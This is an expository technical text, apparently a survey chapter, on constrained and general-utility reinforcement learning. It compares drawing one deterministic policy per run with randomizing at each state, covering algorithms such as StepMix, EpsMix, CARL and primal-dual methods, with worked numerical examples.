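Some systems, such as a wireless transmitter, run for so long that only the average cost per step matters. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, assume that every stationary policy has a single recurrent class, so that it keeps revisiting the same group of states wherever it starts. They note that the average cost of the optimal per-state policy then doesn't depend on the starting state.

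Under this assumption, the average cost of a single run under a per-state policy converges to its expected value with probability 1, because a long run visits the recurrent states repeatedly and the random draws average out. If the policy meets the cost limit in expectation, the long-run average cost of a single run therefore also meets it with probability 1.

Under a lottery, the agent draws one policy for the whole run, so the run settles at that policy's average cost. Suppose the courier never stops and may incur an average cost of at most 0.1 per step. Randomizing at each state gives an average of 0.1 in practically every run, while the lottery gives an average of 1 in 10% of runs and 0 in the rest.

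These are long-run values, and a finite run can still miss them slightly. After 10,000 steps with fresh draws, the average cost has a standard deviation of 0.003. It is above 0.1 in about half of all runs, but above 0.11 in fewer than 1 in 1,000. A designer who needs each long run to stay within the limit can therefore aim for an average slightly below it. A small margin doesn't work for the lottery, because 10% of its runs have an average cost of ten times the limit.

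The scheduler in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* draws one policy at the first step and keeps it. In the paper's numerical example, two sensors report on three sources and may together transmit in at most half of all time slots. No deterministic policy is both optimal and exactly on budget, so the optimal scheduler has to mix policies. Because it draws only once, it stays above or below the budget for the whole run.

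Even "strict feasibility" can describe a mixture of policies before one is drawn. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, it means that an "external mixture" of policies meets the required long-run average with no tolerance, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ bounds the chance that the algorithm learned the environment badly, but not the chance of drawing a policy that violates the constraint.

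A limit on long-run average cost also permits temporary violations by any method. *Adaptive Policies for Sequential Sampling under Incomplete Information and a Cost Constraint* (2012) points out that a policy can earn more than the optimal average for long periods by "borrowing", or exceeding its budget, and still count as feasible. Where the budget is real money due every period, the paper suggests requiring average cost to stay within the limit at every time, not only in the long run.

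Singh and colleagues measure violations on the realized costs of one run. Their "cost regret" after $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t) - bT,$$

where $b$ is now the limit per step. Their learning algorithm keeps the expected value of this excess to about $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Per step, that is about $T^{-1/3}$, which shrinks towards zero. Singh and colleagues need the assumption of a single recurrent class because the agent never starts over. In models with several classes, even a per-state policy can leave different runs at different averages, depending on where each run gets stuck.

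### Redrawing every episode or once per deployment

An agent that works in episodes can redraw its policy before each one, or draw once and keep that policy for its whole deployment. The expected cost per episode is the same either way, but the average cost per episode over $N$ episodes varies by very different amounts.

| Courier's method | Variance of the average cost per episode | Standard deviation after 1,000 episodes |
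|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw at each step | $0.9/N$ | 0.03 |
| Lottery, redrawn every episode | $9/N$ | 0.095 |
| Lottery, drawn once per deployment | 9 | 3 |

With redrawing, the average cost of a deployment converges to 1, but it takes ten times as many episodes as with fresh draws to become equally precise. If the courier draws only once, running more episodes doesn't bring the average closer to 1.

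Redrawing also makes at least one bad episode much more likely. Over 30 episodes, a courier who redraws every episode has a 95.8% chance of drawing "always fast" at least once, compared with 10% for a courier who draws once for the whole deployment. Redrawing is better if costs simply add up, but drawing once may be better if a single episode with a cost of 10 would cause irreversible damage. If the courier instead draws at each step, the chance of any such episode in 30 is about 3 in a billion.

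A large fleet can hide the effects of drawing once. If 1,000 couriers each draw one policy for life, the fleet's average cost per episode is close to 1, again with a standard deviation of 0.095, so the owner bears about the planned cost. But about 100 couriers are fast in every episode, and anyone who bears the costs of one of them bears ten times the limit each time.

An agent can't redraw its policy at arbitrary times without changing the averages. For example, the stay-or-quit agent stays far less often if it tosses its fair coin at every visit instead of once per episode. Redrawing between episodes doesn't change the averages, because every episode starts from the same distribution of states.

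In an endless run, the agent can redraw its policy whenever it returns to some fixed state, provided that it keeps returning there under every policy in the lottery. A policy that takes longer to return governs more steps per draw, so the agent has to adjust the odds. If policy $i$ takes $\tau_i$ steps on average to return and should govern a fraction $w_i$ of all steps, the agent should draw it with probability proportional to $w_i/\tau_i$. For example, if one policy returns after 2 steps on average and another after 8, the agent has to draw the first 80% of the time to spend half of its steps under each. The average cost of every run then converges to the lottery's expected value.

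### StepMix and EpsMix

A learning agent has a further reason to randomize, because it must try new policies before it knows whether they meet the constraint. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents two algorithms for this problem. StepMix randomizes at each step, while EpsMix draws a policy before each episode.

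Li and colleagues constrain reward instead of cost, requiring the expected total reward in every episode to be at least some threshold $\theta$. If each of the $H$ steps has a cost of 1 minus its reward, this is the same as limiting the expected cost to $H - \theta$. Earlier work applied the threshold to the total over all episodes so far, so an agent could play safe at first and take more risk later. Applying the threshold to each episode separately prevents this.

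The agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected reward exceeds $\theta$ by a margin $\kappa$, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Before each episode, it estimates them from past episodes and computes an optimistic policy, which would be best if the uncertain estimates turned out favourably. For each policy it considers, it also computes a lower bound that the policy's true expected reward is very likely to reach.

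EpsMix compares these lower bounds with the threshold. Let $v_o$ be the bound for the optimistic policy and $v_b$ the bound for the baseline.

1. If $v_o \ge \theta$, the agent follows the optimistic policy.
2. If only $v_b \ge \theta$, the agent draws the optimistic policy with probability $\rho$ and the baseline otherwise, choosing $\rho$ so that $\rho v_o + (1-\rho) v_b = \theta$. It then follows the drawn policy for the whole episode.
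3. If both bounds are below $\theta$, the agent follows the baseline and collects more data.

StepMix constructs a series of $H+1$ candidates between the two policies. Candidate $h$ follows the baseline for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy after that. The agent finds the smallest $h$ whose lower bound $v_h$ is at least $\theta$. If this is candidate 0, the agent follows the optimistic policy throughout, and if no candidate qualifies, it follows the baseline. Otherwise, it mixes candidate $h$ with candidate $h-1$, whose bound is below $\theta$. At each state, it gives the action probabilities of candidate $h-1$ the weight

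$$\rho = \frac{v_h - \theta}{v_h - v_{h-1}}$$

and those of candidate $h$ the weight $1-\rho$.

Suppose episodes have three steps, the threshold is 2.2, and the lower bounds for candidates 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 2.4, 2.3, 1.9 and 1.4. EpsMix draws the optimistic policy, with a bound of 1.4, in 20% of episodes and the baseline in the other 80%. StepMix mixes candidate 2 with candidate 1, giving candidate 1 a weight of $(2.3-2.2)/(2.3-1.9) = 0.25$. Both mixtures have a lower bound of exactly 2.2.

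EpsMix meets the threshold only on average over its random draw of a policy for the episode. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy drawn "may be below the threshold" in expected return, and they call EpsMix less conservative than StepMix for this reason.

StepMix's two candidate policies differ only at step $h$, which occurs once per episode, so mixing them there is equivalent to drawing one of them before the episode. In the example, the agent could make this draw at the start, and in 25% of episodes it would draw a policy with a bound of only 1.9. StepMix is still more cautious here because it mixes two neighbouring candidates, so the weaker one isn't as far below the threshold as the optimistic policy.

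The theoretical guarantees are the same for both algorithms. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected reward meets the threshold in every episode, where EpsMix's expectation includes its draw. The $\delta$ again covers errors in the learned estimates, not bad luck in an episode. At the same time, the regret, which is the total expected reward that the agent loses compared with an optimal policy, is at most of the order

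$$\sqrt{H^3SAN} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\,\Delta\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2} + \frac{S}{\kappa}\right)$$

over $N$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\Delta$ is the difference in expected reward between the optimal policy and the baseline.

Only the first term grows with $N$, apart from logarithms, and it matches the best possible rate for learning without any constraint. The last term is the loss due to caution, which is larger when the baseline has little margin. It comes from the limited number of episodes in which the agent follows the baseline or a mixture instead of the optimistic policy. Randomization can be temporary here because the constraint concerns the reward itself, so the best policy also satisfies it. When maximizing reward conflicts with satisfying the constraint, as for the courier, the agent may have to randomize even after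 it has learned everything.

An agent without a known baseline can learn one from recorded episodes of a safe policy. If that policy exceeds the threshold by $2\bar\kappa$, about $H^5SA/\bar\kappa^2$ episodes are enough for similar guarantees.

Li and colleagues ran small experiments. In the main one, they ran each algorithm ten times in a randomly generated environment with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Both algorithms stayed on the baseline at first and then converged to the optimal policy without violating the constraint, with EpsMix converging slightly faster. An algorithm without the constraint also found the optimal policy but violated the threshold in early episodes. Raising the threshold delayed convergence, while a better baseline helped. Learning the baseline from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes made little difference.

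Li and colleagues compared their algorithms, StepMix and EpsMix, with two earlier ones, DOPE and OptPess-LP, in a second environment with four states and two actions. None of the four algorithms violated the constraint. DOPE started exploring first but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

These experiments tracked expected returns, so they don't show how often a single run fell below the threshold. This matters because the paper's motivation is to keep a robot from being damaged while it learns to walk. Whichever algorithm it uses, the robot can still fall in a particular episode even if its expected reward is above the threshold in every episode.

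### Later algorithms

Several later algorithms also mix a safe policy with a more promising one. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), where an adversary can change the rewards between episodes, the S-OPS algorithm randomizes in each episode between an optimistic policy and one that meets the constraints with a margin. The paper calls the resulting policy non-Markovian because the agent's later choices depend on a draw that the state doesn't record. A follow-up on the same problem, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), defines a feasible policy as one whose expected cost is within every limit, so "hard" constraints in this literature can still be constraints on an average.

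*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) uses a mixture of policies to adapt a trained agent to a new task. The agent starts with a policy known to be feasible and gradually shifts weight to a candidate that may violate the constraint on its own. The paper's guarantee applies to the mixture, so such a candidate is acceptable as long as its weight is small enough.

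Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, avoid deploying such a mixture. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, handles environments with too many states to list and assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in known features. It uses a per-state policy with a single parameter, the safety weight, that balances reward against safety. Before each episode, the agent searches for the smallest safety weight at which a pessimistic estimate meets the constraint. If even a very large weight fails, the agent uses a known safe policy instead. The number of episodes in which this happens grows only logarithmically.

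A mixture of the safe policy and the optimal one appears only in the proof, to bound the regret. With high probability, every policy the agent deploys meets the constraint in expectation, so no draw before the episode can select a policy that violates it. This guarantee doesn't cover individual runs. Kitamura and colleagues argue for limits on whole episodes with the example of a drone, which can tolerate high energy use for a while but not an empty battery. A limit on expected energy use would allow some flights to drain the battery if others used less.

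*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee. It limits only the cumulative violation over all training episodes, and notes that this doesn't make each episode safe. It distinguishes a "soft" violation, in which good episodes offset bad ones, from a "hard" violation, in which they don't. If the limit is 1 and the expected cost alternates between 0 and 2, the soft violation is zero after every second episode, while the hard violation grows by 1 every two episodes. Low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones in the soft measure just as low-cost policies offset high-cost ones in a lottery's expected cost, even if the agent never draws a policy at random.

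## Objectives that score each run separately

Some objectives apply a scoring function to visit counts instead of summing rewards. For example, a designer may want a robot to visit all parts of a building equally often, or to divide its time as a human expert does. The designer can score either the expected counts or each run's own counts. A lottery and its matching per-state policy always have the same expected counts, so they get the same score under the first option, but their average scores can differ when the designer scores each run separately.

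### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

In episodes of fixed length, let $\hat d$ be the share of visits that each state-action pair gets in one run, and let $\bar d = \mathbb{E}[\hat d]$ be the expected share. Given a scoring function $F$, the designer can use either $F(\bar d)$, the score of the expected shares, or $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)]$, the expected score of a single run.

Both methods of randomizing have the same $\bar d$, so they have the same $F(\bar d)$ for any function $F$. If $F$ is linear (a weighted sum of the shares), as total reward is, then $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)] = F(\bar d)$, so the methods tie on both measures.

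Suppose instead that $F$ is concave, so that its graph never rises above any of its tangents. For the tangent at $\bar d$, with slope $g$, this means

$$F(\hat d) \le F(\bar d) + g \cdot (\hat d - \bar d).$$

The last term has an expected value of zero, so $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)] \le F(\bar d)$, which is Jensen's inequality. The inequality is reversed for a convex function, which never falls below its tangents. The gap is zero if every run has the same shares, and it usually grows as the runs differ more.

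Suppose a robot starts in a corridor and makes ten visits, each to a left or a right room, returning to the corridor every time. It should cover both rooms evenly. A common measure of evenness is entropy. If $p$ is the share of visits to the left room, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the robot visits only one room.

| Method | Entropy of the expected visits | Average entropy within one run |
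|---|---|---|
| Lottery, "always left" or "always right" | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin at each visit | 1 | 0.92 |
| Alternate between the rooms | 1 | 1 |

If the robot tosses a coin at each visit, only 24.6% of runs split exactly five to five, but most are close. Even a seven-to-three split has an entropy of 0.88. Alternating between the rooms splits every run evenly, but the robot has to remember which room it visited last.

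For some functions, the gap has a simple exact form. If the score is the squared distance from a target $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat d - q\|^2\big] = \|\bar d - q\|^2 + \sum_{s,a} \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat d(s,a)\big).$$

If the target is half the visits to each room, both methods match it in expectation. A single run's squared distance from the target averages 0.5 for the lottery and 0.05 for the coin tosses.

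### Tail costs and fixed penalties

The courier's owner may care most about the worst runs. One measure is the mean cost of the worst 10% of runs, called conditional value at risk. Under the lottery, these are exactly the "always fast" runs, so the measure is 10.

With a fresh draw at each step, about 7.0% of runs cost 3 or more, and these runs contribute 0.225 to the expected cost. Runs that cost 2 make up the remaining 3.0% of the worst 10% and contribute 0.060. The mean cost over the worst 10% is therefore about (0.225 + 0.060) / 0.1 = 2.85.

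The lottery is the worst possible method for any convex penalty $\varphi$ on a run's total cost, that is, one for which each further unit of cost hurts at least as much as the one before. Such a function lies on or below the straight line between its values at 0 and 10:

$$\varphi(C) \le \left(1-\frac{C}{10}\right)\varphi(0) + \frac{C}{10}\,\varphi(10).$$

If the mean cost is 1, taking the expectation of both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(C)] \le 0.9\,\varphi(0) + 0.1\,\varphi(10)$. The right side is the lottery's expected penalty, so no other ten-step method with the same mean cost can have a higher expected penalty. When the penalty is the squared cost, this gives the earlier bound on the variance.

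A fixed penalty can reverse the ranking. Suppose the courier pays a fine of 5 for any run that costs more than 1, however large the excess. The lottery breaches the limit less often, so its expected fine is 0.5, compared with 1.32 for fresh draws. Subtracting the expected fine from the expected reward of 1 leaves 0.5 for the lottery and −0.32 for fresh draws. Once a run has breached the limit, further fast steps add nothing to the fine, so concentrating them in a few runs lowers the expected fine.

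### A limited number of runs

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) criticize the common practice of scoring the expected visits even when the agent will run only a few times. They call $F(\bar d)$ the infinite-trials objective, because the pooled visits of many independent runs approach the expected shares. Their finite-trials objective is the expected score of the pooled visits from $n$ runs.

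Pooling runs raises the lottery's entropy if the robot redraws its policy for every run. Over ten runs, the pooled visits have an average entropy of 0.92 bits, the same as a single run with fresh draws at each state. With fresh draws, ten pooled runs reach about 0.993 bits.

Mutti and colleagues show that the number of runs doesn't matter for expected reward, with or without a linear constraint on expected visits, so it doesn't affect a constrained MDP with a limit on expected cost. It does matter for imitation, exploration, risk aversion and learning a set of diverse skills.

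They also bound how much an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong objective. Suppose that changing the visit shares by a total of $x$ changes the score by at most $Lx$. For episodes of $T$ steps with $S$ states, the policy that is best for infinitely many runs falls short of the best policy for $n$ runs by at most

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof compares each policy's finite-trials score with its infinite-trials score, and then bounds how far the observed visits at each step can stray from their expected values.

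The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but it is of little use for small numbers of runs. Two sets of visit shares can differ by at most 2 in total, so the loss cannot exceed $2L$. With three states, six steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound falls below $2L$ only after about 5,300 runs.

The evidence for a real loss in a single run therefore comes from the paper's numerical study. Mutti and colleagues built three small environments and computed the best policy for infinitely many runs and the best policy for one run in each. They then compared the two policies over 1,000 single runs:

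- In the exploration task, the agent had six steps to cover three states evenly. The single-run policy did so every time. The infinite-trials policy randomized in all three states and sometimes covered them unevenly.
- The risk task resembled an investment choice over five steps, with a safe state, a risky state with higher rewards and a penalty state. The score was the mean reward in the worst 40% of outcomes. The single-run policy did significantly better because it could react to earlier gains and losses.
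- In the imitation task, an expert spent one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. Over twelve steps, the single-run policy matched these shares exactly, while the infinite-trials policy sometimes missed them.

The study compares per-state policies with policies that use memory, so it doesn't test lotteries over deterministic policies. But Kuhn's construction implies that an agent with memory can maximize its expected score in one run without randomness, because the best deterministic policy in a lottery scores at least as well as the lottery.

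This argument fails for pooled runs. Suppose the robot makes only one visit per run and remembers nothing between runs. A deterministic policy always visits the same room, so the entropy stays at 0. A robot that tosses a coin visits both rooms in half of all pairs of runs, so the entropy over two runs averages 0.5 bits.

Memory makes planning much harder. Mutti and colleagues turn the single-run problem into an ordinary MDP by treating each history as a state and giving the whole score as a reward at the end. The number of states then grows exponentially with episode length. A stationary policy uses only the last state of each history, which may not be enough to choose well. The corridor robot has this problem because it can't tell from the corridor which room it has neglected.

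Many researchers still use the infinite-trials form. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) define the objective as a function of expected visits.

### Runs that never end

Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference between finite and infinite trials disappears when runs never end. In their paper on the number of trials, Santos and colleagues show that whether it disappears depends on discounting and the structure of the model.

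With discounting, early steps keep most of the weight, so the luck of a single run never averages out. In the paper's example, the agent moves from the start state to one of two absorbing states, with equal probability, and stays there. Suppose the score is the sum of the squared discounted shares of time spent in the three states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected shares score 0.415, while each run scores 0.82. Both methods of randomizing give these scores because the agent makes only one random choice.

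The paper proves a minimum gap for any per-state policy if the score is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic function with coefficient $c/2$. For $n$ runs, the gap is at least

$$\frac{c}{2n}\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat d(s,a)\big).$$

For the sum of squares, $c = 2$ and the bound is exact. In the example, the variances add up to 0.405, which is the difference between 0.82 and 0.415. Longer runs can't remove this gap, but averaging over more runs reduces it.

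Without discounting, a single run's long-run visit frequencies can match the expected ones. Santos and colleagues prove that the expected score of a single run equals the score of the expected frequencies for every per-state policy, if the score is continuous and bounded and every deterministic policy has a single recurrent class. With several recurrent classes, the two can differ.

This theorem doesn't extend to lotteries. Suppose the corridor robot never stops. If it tosses a coin at each state, the entropy of practically every run approaches 1 bit. If it instead draws "always left" or "always right" at the start, the entropy of its run stays at 0, although each of these policies has only one recurrent class.

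Santos and colleagues tested fixed policies in three small models, using 100 random seeds. With discounting, the gap persisted for small numbers of runs, even when each run was infinitely long. As the discount factor approached 1, the gap vanished in the exploration and imitation models but not in the model with two absorbing states. When they gave every state a small chance of leading to any other, which left a single recurrent class, the gap vanished in all three models as the discount factor approached 1. They credit Derman's 1970 book as the first to distinguish the two kinds of objective.

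### Planning for a single run

In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) look for the best policy for one discounted run. They prove that in some models, even when policies may randomize at each state, a policy that uses the time step beats every stationary policy, and a policy that uses the whole history does better still.

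Their planner includes the discounted visit counts so far in the state. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, these counts identify the whole history, because each step has a different weight. There are as many augmented states as histories, but the agent can update the counts easily after each step.

Finding the best policy is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof uses the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. At each state, the agent includes or skips one number. Its score is the squared distance between its total and the target, so a policy that scores zero solves the problem.

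At each step, the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of computing a complete policy. The search simulates possible continuations from the current state, simulating promising actions more often. It plans for a fixed number of steps $H$, which adds an error of at most $8L\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 100$, this is about $0.0002L$.

Santos and colleagues ran the planner with 4,000 simulations per step and compared it with random actions and with the per-state policy that is best for the expected visits. The table gives average scores over ten runs, where lower is better.

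| Task | Environment | Random actions | Best policy for expected visits | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Small model | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration | FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration | Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration | Mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation | Small model | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation | FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
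| Imitation | Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation | Mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Largest of three costs | Small model | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Tree search did better in every task except Taxi imitation, where it tied. The results show that planning with memory helps in a single run, but the experiments did not test drawing one deterministic policy per episode. Tree search also needs a simulator and a table of counts that may be too big for large environments.

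A good average score can still hide some very bad runs. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, therefore score the whole distribution of single-run results with the entropic risk measure. For a cost $C$ it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big].$$

This is approximately the mean when $\beta$ is close to zero, and it gives more weight to high costs as $\beta$ grows. For the courier, $\beta = 0.1$ gives 1.59 for the lottery and 1.05 for fresh draws, while $\beta = 1$ gives 7.70 for the lottery and 1.59 for fresh draws.

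The paper's motivating example is a robot that should explore three rooms but may break down on the way to the third. A cautious robot alternates between the two safe rooms, while a less cautious one risks the trip to the third. In a larger test, an agent explored a 10-by-10 grid where it could get stuck on difficult terrain. Over 128 runs, raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1,000 cut the worst cost from 0.93 to 0.48 but raised the average from 0.167 to 0.30.

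### Several objectives at once

Researchers who study agents with several objectives face the same choice. Each run produces a vector of total rewards, called returns, and a utility function turns this vector into a single number. The scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion applies the function to the expected returns, while the expected scalarised returns (ESR) criterion applies it to each run's returns and then averages the results. The two criteria are equivalent for linear utility functions but can differ for nonlinear ones.

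*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a one-state model with three actions, whose rewards on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Suppose an episode has ten steps and utility is the product of the two returns, so a run has zero utility if its return on either objective is zero.

| Rule | Expected returns | Utility of expected returns (SER) | Expected utility of returns (ESR) |
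|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, always (3, 0) or always (0, 3) | (15, 15) | 225 | 0 |
| Fair coin between them at each step | (15, 15) | 225 | 202.5 |
| Alternate between them | (15, 15) | 225 | 225 |
| Always (1, 1) | (10, 10) | 100 | 100 |

Under SER, the lottery is as good as alternating and better than always choosing (1, 1). Under ESR, it is the worst of the four. The survey recommends lotteries among deterministic policies for nonlinear utilities and mentions per-state randomization as another option. These two options are interchangeable only because the survey's recommendation uses SER.

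The survey describes SER as appropriate when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate. ESR fits better when there are only a few runs or each run affects a different person. For example, a patient who receives one course of treatment gains nothing from a good average outcome over other patients. The survey adds that tossing a coin to choose a treatment may be inappropriate in any case.

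ESR is harder to optimize because the best action can depend on past rewards. In another of the survey's examples, utility is the smaller of two returns, and the agent chooses between a final reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), then (4, 4) is better, with a utility of 7 instead of 3. If it has earned (5, 0), then (0, 5) is better, with a utility of 5 instead of 4. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a nonlinear utility doesn't split into past and future parts, which invalidates the Bellman equation that many learning methods rely on.

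The survey reported no known work on multi-objective MDPs that used ESR. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) still describes ESR as understudied, since most published algorithms use SER or a linear utility. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), however, reports that ESR is the more common criterion in multi-objective game theory.

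## Which form planners and learning algorithms return

Designers often get a lottery or a per-state policy without choosing between them. A planner that computes visit counts usually returns a per-state policy, while a learner that trains one policy after another often returns a lottery over those policies. The risks of a single run can therefore depend on the choice of solver.

### Linear programs over visit counts

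The linear program for a constrained MDP has one unknown per state-action pair, so its solution is an occupancy measure. Dividing each state-action count by the total for its state gives the action probabilities at that state. The solution doesn't list deterministic policies, so a designer who wants to draw one per episode has to run a separate conversion.

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues start from the same program and recover the policy by the same division, but they don't assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Their algorithm learns from samples and aims for slightly stricter limits than the real ones to leave room for learning errors. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective without violating the constraints, compared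 with $1/\varepsilon^5$ for an earlier method with zero violation. The comparison is slightly uneven because the new algorithm requires a simulator that can produce a next state for any state-action pair on request, and the earlier method does not.

### Putting a price on the constraint

Scalarisation avoids the large linear program by charging the agent a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and then solving an ordinary MDP. If $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ are the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$, and $b$ is the limit, the best score at price $\lambda$ is

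$$L(\lambda) = \max_\pi\, \big[R(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - b)\big].$$

For the courier with a limit of 1, "always fast" scores $10 - 9\lambda$ and "always careful" scores $\lambda$. "Always fast" scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 1, and "always careful" does when $\lambda$ is above 1. The function $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 1, the most reward the courier can earn within the limit.

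At that Lagrange multiplier the two policies tie, and a solver could return either. No multiplier makes a deterministic solver return a policy that uses exactly the budget. The right multiplier identifies the policies to mix, but finding the proportions takes another step.

*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* presents an algorithm called CARL that carries out both steps. The agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected primary cost, such as time, while keeping expected secondary costs, such as money, within their limits. CARL works as follows:

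1. Set all prices to zero.
2. Add the priced secondary costs to the primary cost and solve the resulting ordinary problem. CARL uses heuristic search, which explores only the states that look promising.
3. Compare the solution's secondary costs with their limits. The differences show in which direction to move the prices. CARL adjusts one price at a time and returns to step 2 until the score stops improving.
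4. At the final prices, find every action that belongs to some optimal deterministic policy.
5. Using only those actions, solve a small system of equations and inequalities for the visit counts. The counts must give the optimal primary cost, respect every limit, and exactly reach each limit with a positive price.
6. Divide the counts to get the action probabilities for each state.

CARL thus finds its ingredients as deterministic policies, combines them through visit counts, and returns a per-state policy.

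The paper illustrates this with a commuter who can run, take a taxi, or walk to a station where half the trains are cancelled. The commuter wants to arrive as early as possible with an expected price of at most 15 and an expected effort of at most 10. The only optimal solution is to run with probability 1/2 and take a taxi otherwise, since always taking a taxi is too expensive and always running is too tiring. The commuter makes this choice only once, at home, so drawing a policy in advance would produce the same distribution of trips.

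An earlier algorithm by Hong and Williams searches for prices in a similar way but looks for the best single deterministic policy. The optimal prices don't identify that policy directly, so the algorithm must check deterministic policies one by one in a second, computationally intensive stage. The policy it finds can also have a higher primary cost than the best randomized policy.

The benchmarks covered five types of problem, including drone rescues, elevator scheduling and a printer with unreliable parts. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 instances, compared with 808 for the earlier methods, which solve linear programs over visit counts. On problems where every method solved every instance, CARL was ten times as fast on average as the strongest competitor.

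Part of this advantage comes from the benchmarks. CARL solved only 6.7 penalized problems per instance on average, because many instances had a single limit or an optimal penalty weight of zero for most limits. The older methods did better on several problems with one elevator, and one of them was faster on printer problems with a strict limit on failures. CARL's heuristics ignore the secondary limits, so the heuristics are less informative when those limits are tight.

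Adjusting one price at a time can also get stuck. In an example from the paper, three actions lead straight to the goal, and both secondary limits are 1:

| Action | Primary cost | First secondary cost | Second secondary cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 11 |

With both multipliers at zero, the score is 1. Raising only the first multiplier lowers C's penalized cost, because C stays below the first limit. Raising only the second does the same for B. Either change lowers the score, so the search stops at 1, although setting both multipliers to 2 would give the correct value of 10. CARL can detect such a failure because the policy it extracts has a higher primary cost than the score. It then switches to a slower method that always converges.

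### Learning while the price moves

A learning agent usually can't afford to solve a complete MDP for every price. Primal-dual methods instead improve the policy a little at the current price, then change the price and repeat. After a policy $\pi_t$, the new price is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(C(\pi_t) - b)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises after a violation and falls when the policy stays below the limit.

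Suppose the courier starts with a price of 0.95 and a step size of 0.1, and fully switches to the best deterministic policy in every round. A fast round raises the price by 0.9, and a careful round lowers it by 0.1.

| Round | Price | Best policy | Its expected cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Always fast | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.85 | Always careful | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.55 | Always careful | 0 | 2 |
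| 10 | 1.05 | Always careful | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.95 | Always fast | 10 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 1.05 | Always careful | 0 | 1 |

The same ten rounds repeat forever. Over each full cycle, the average reward and cost are both 1, which is optimal. But however long training continues, the latest policy either exceeds the cost limit or earns no reward.

To get the average performance, the courier can store the policies from the first ten rounds and draw one with equal probability before each episode. One of the ten is "always fast" and nine are "always careful", so this is the original lottery.

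The designer could instead average the ten policies' visit counts and divide each action's average by the total for its state, which gives the per-state policy that is fast with probability 0.1. In a large environment, the designer may have no table of visit counts, but can still store the policies and draw one of them.

Practical methods change the policy gradually. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analyse one such method, NPG-PD, in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. It updates the policy by natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that accounts for how much a change in the parameters changes the action probabilities. The reward shortfall and the constraint violation, both averaged over all rounds, fall below $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With exact gradients and a table of action probabilities, this rate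 doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

In the notation used here, the guarantee limits

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(C(\pi_t) - b\big)\right\}.$$

The maximum applies after averaging, so a small value is compatible with large violations by many individual policies, including the last one.

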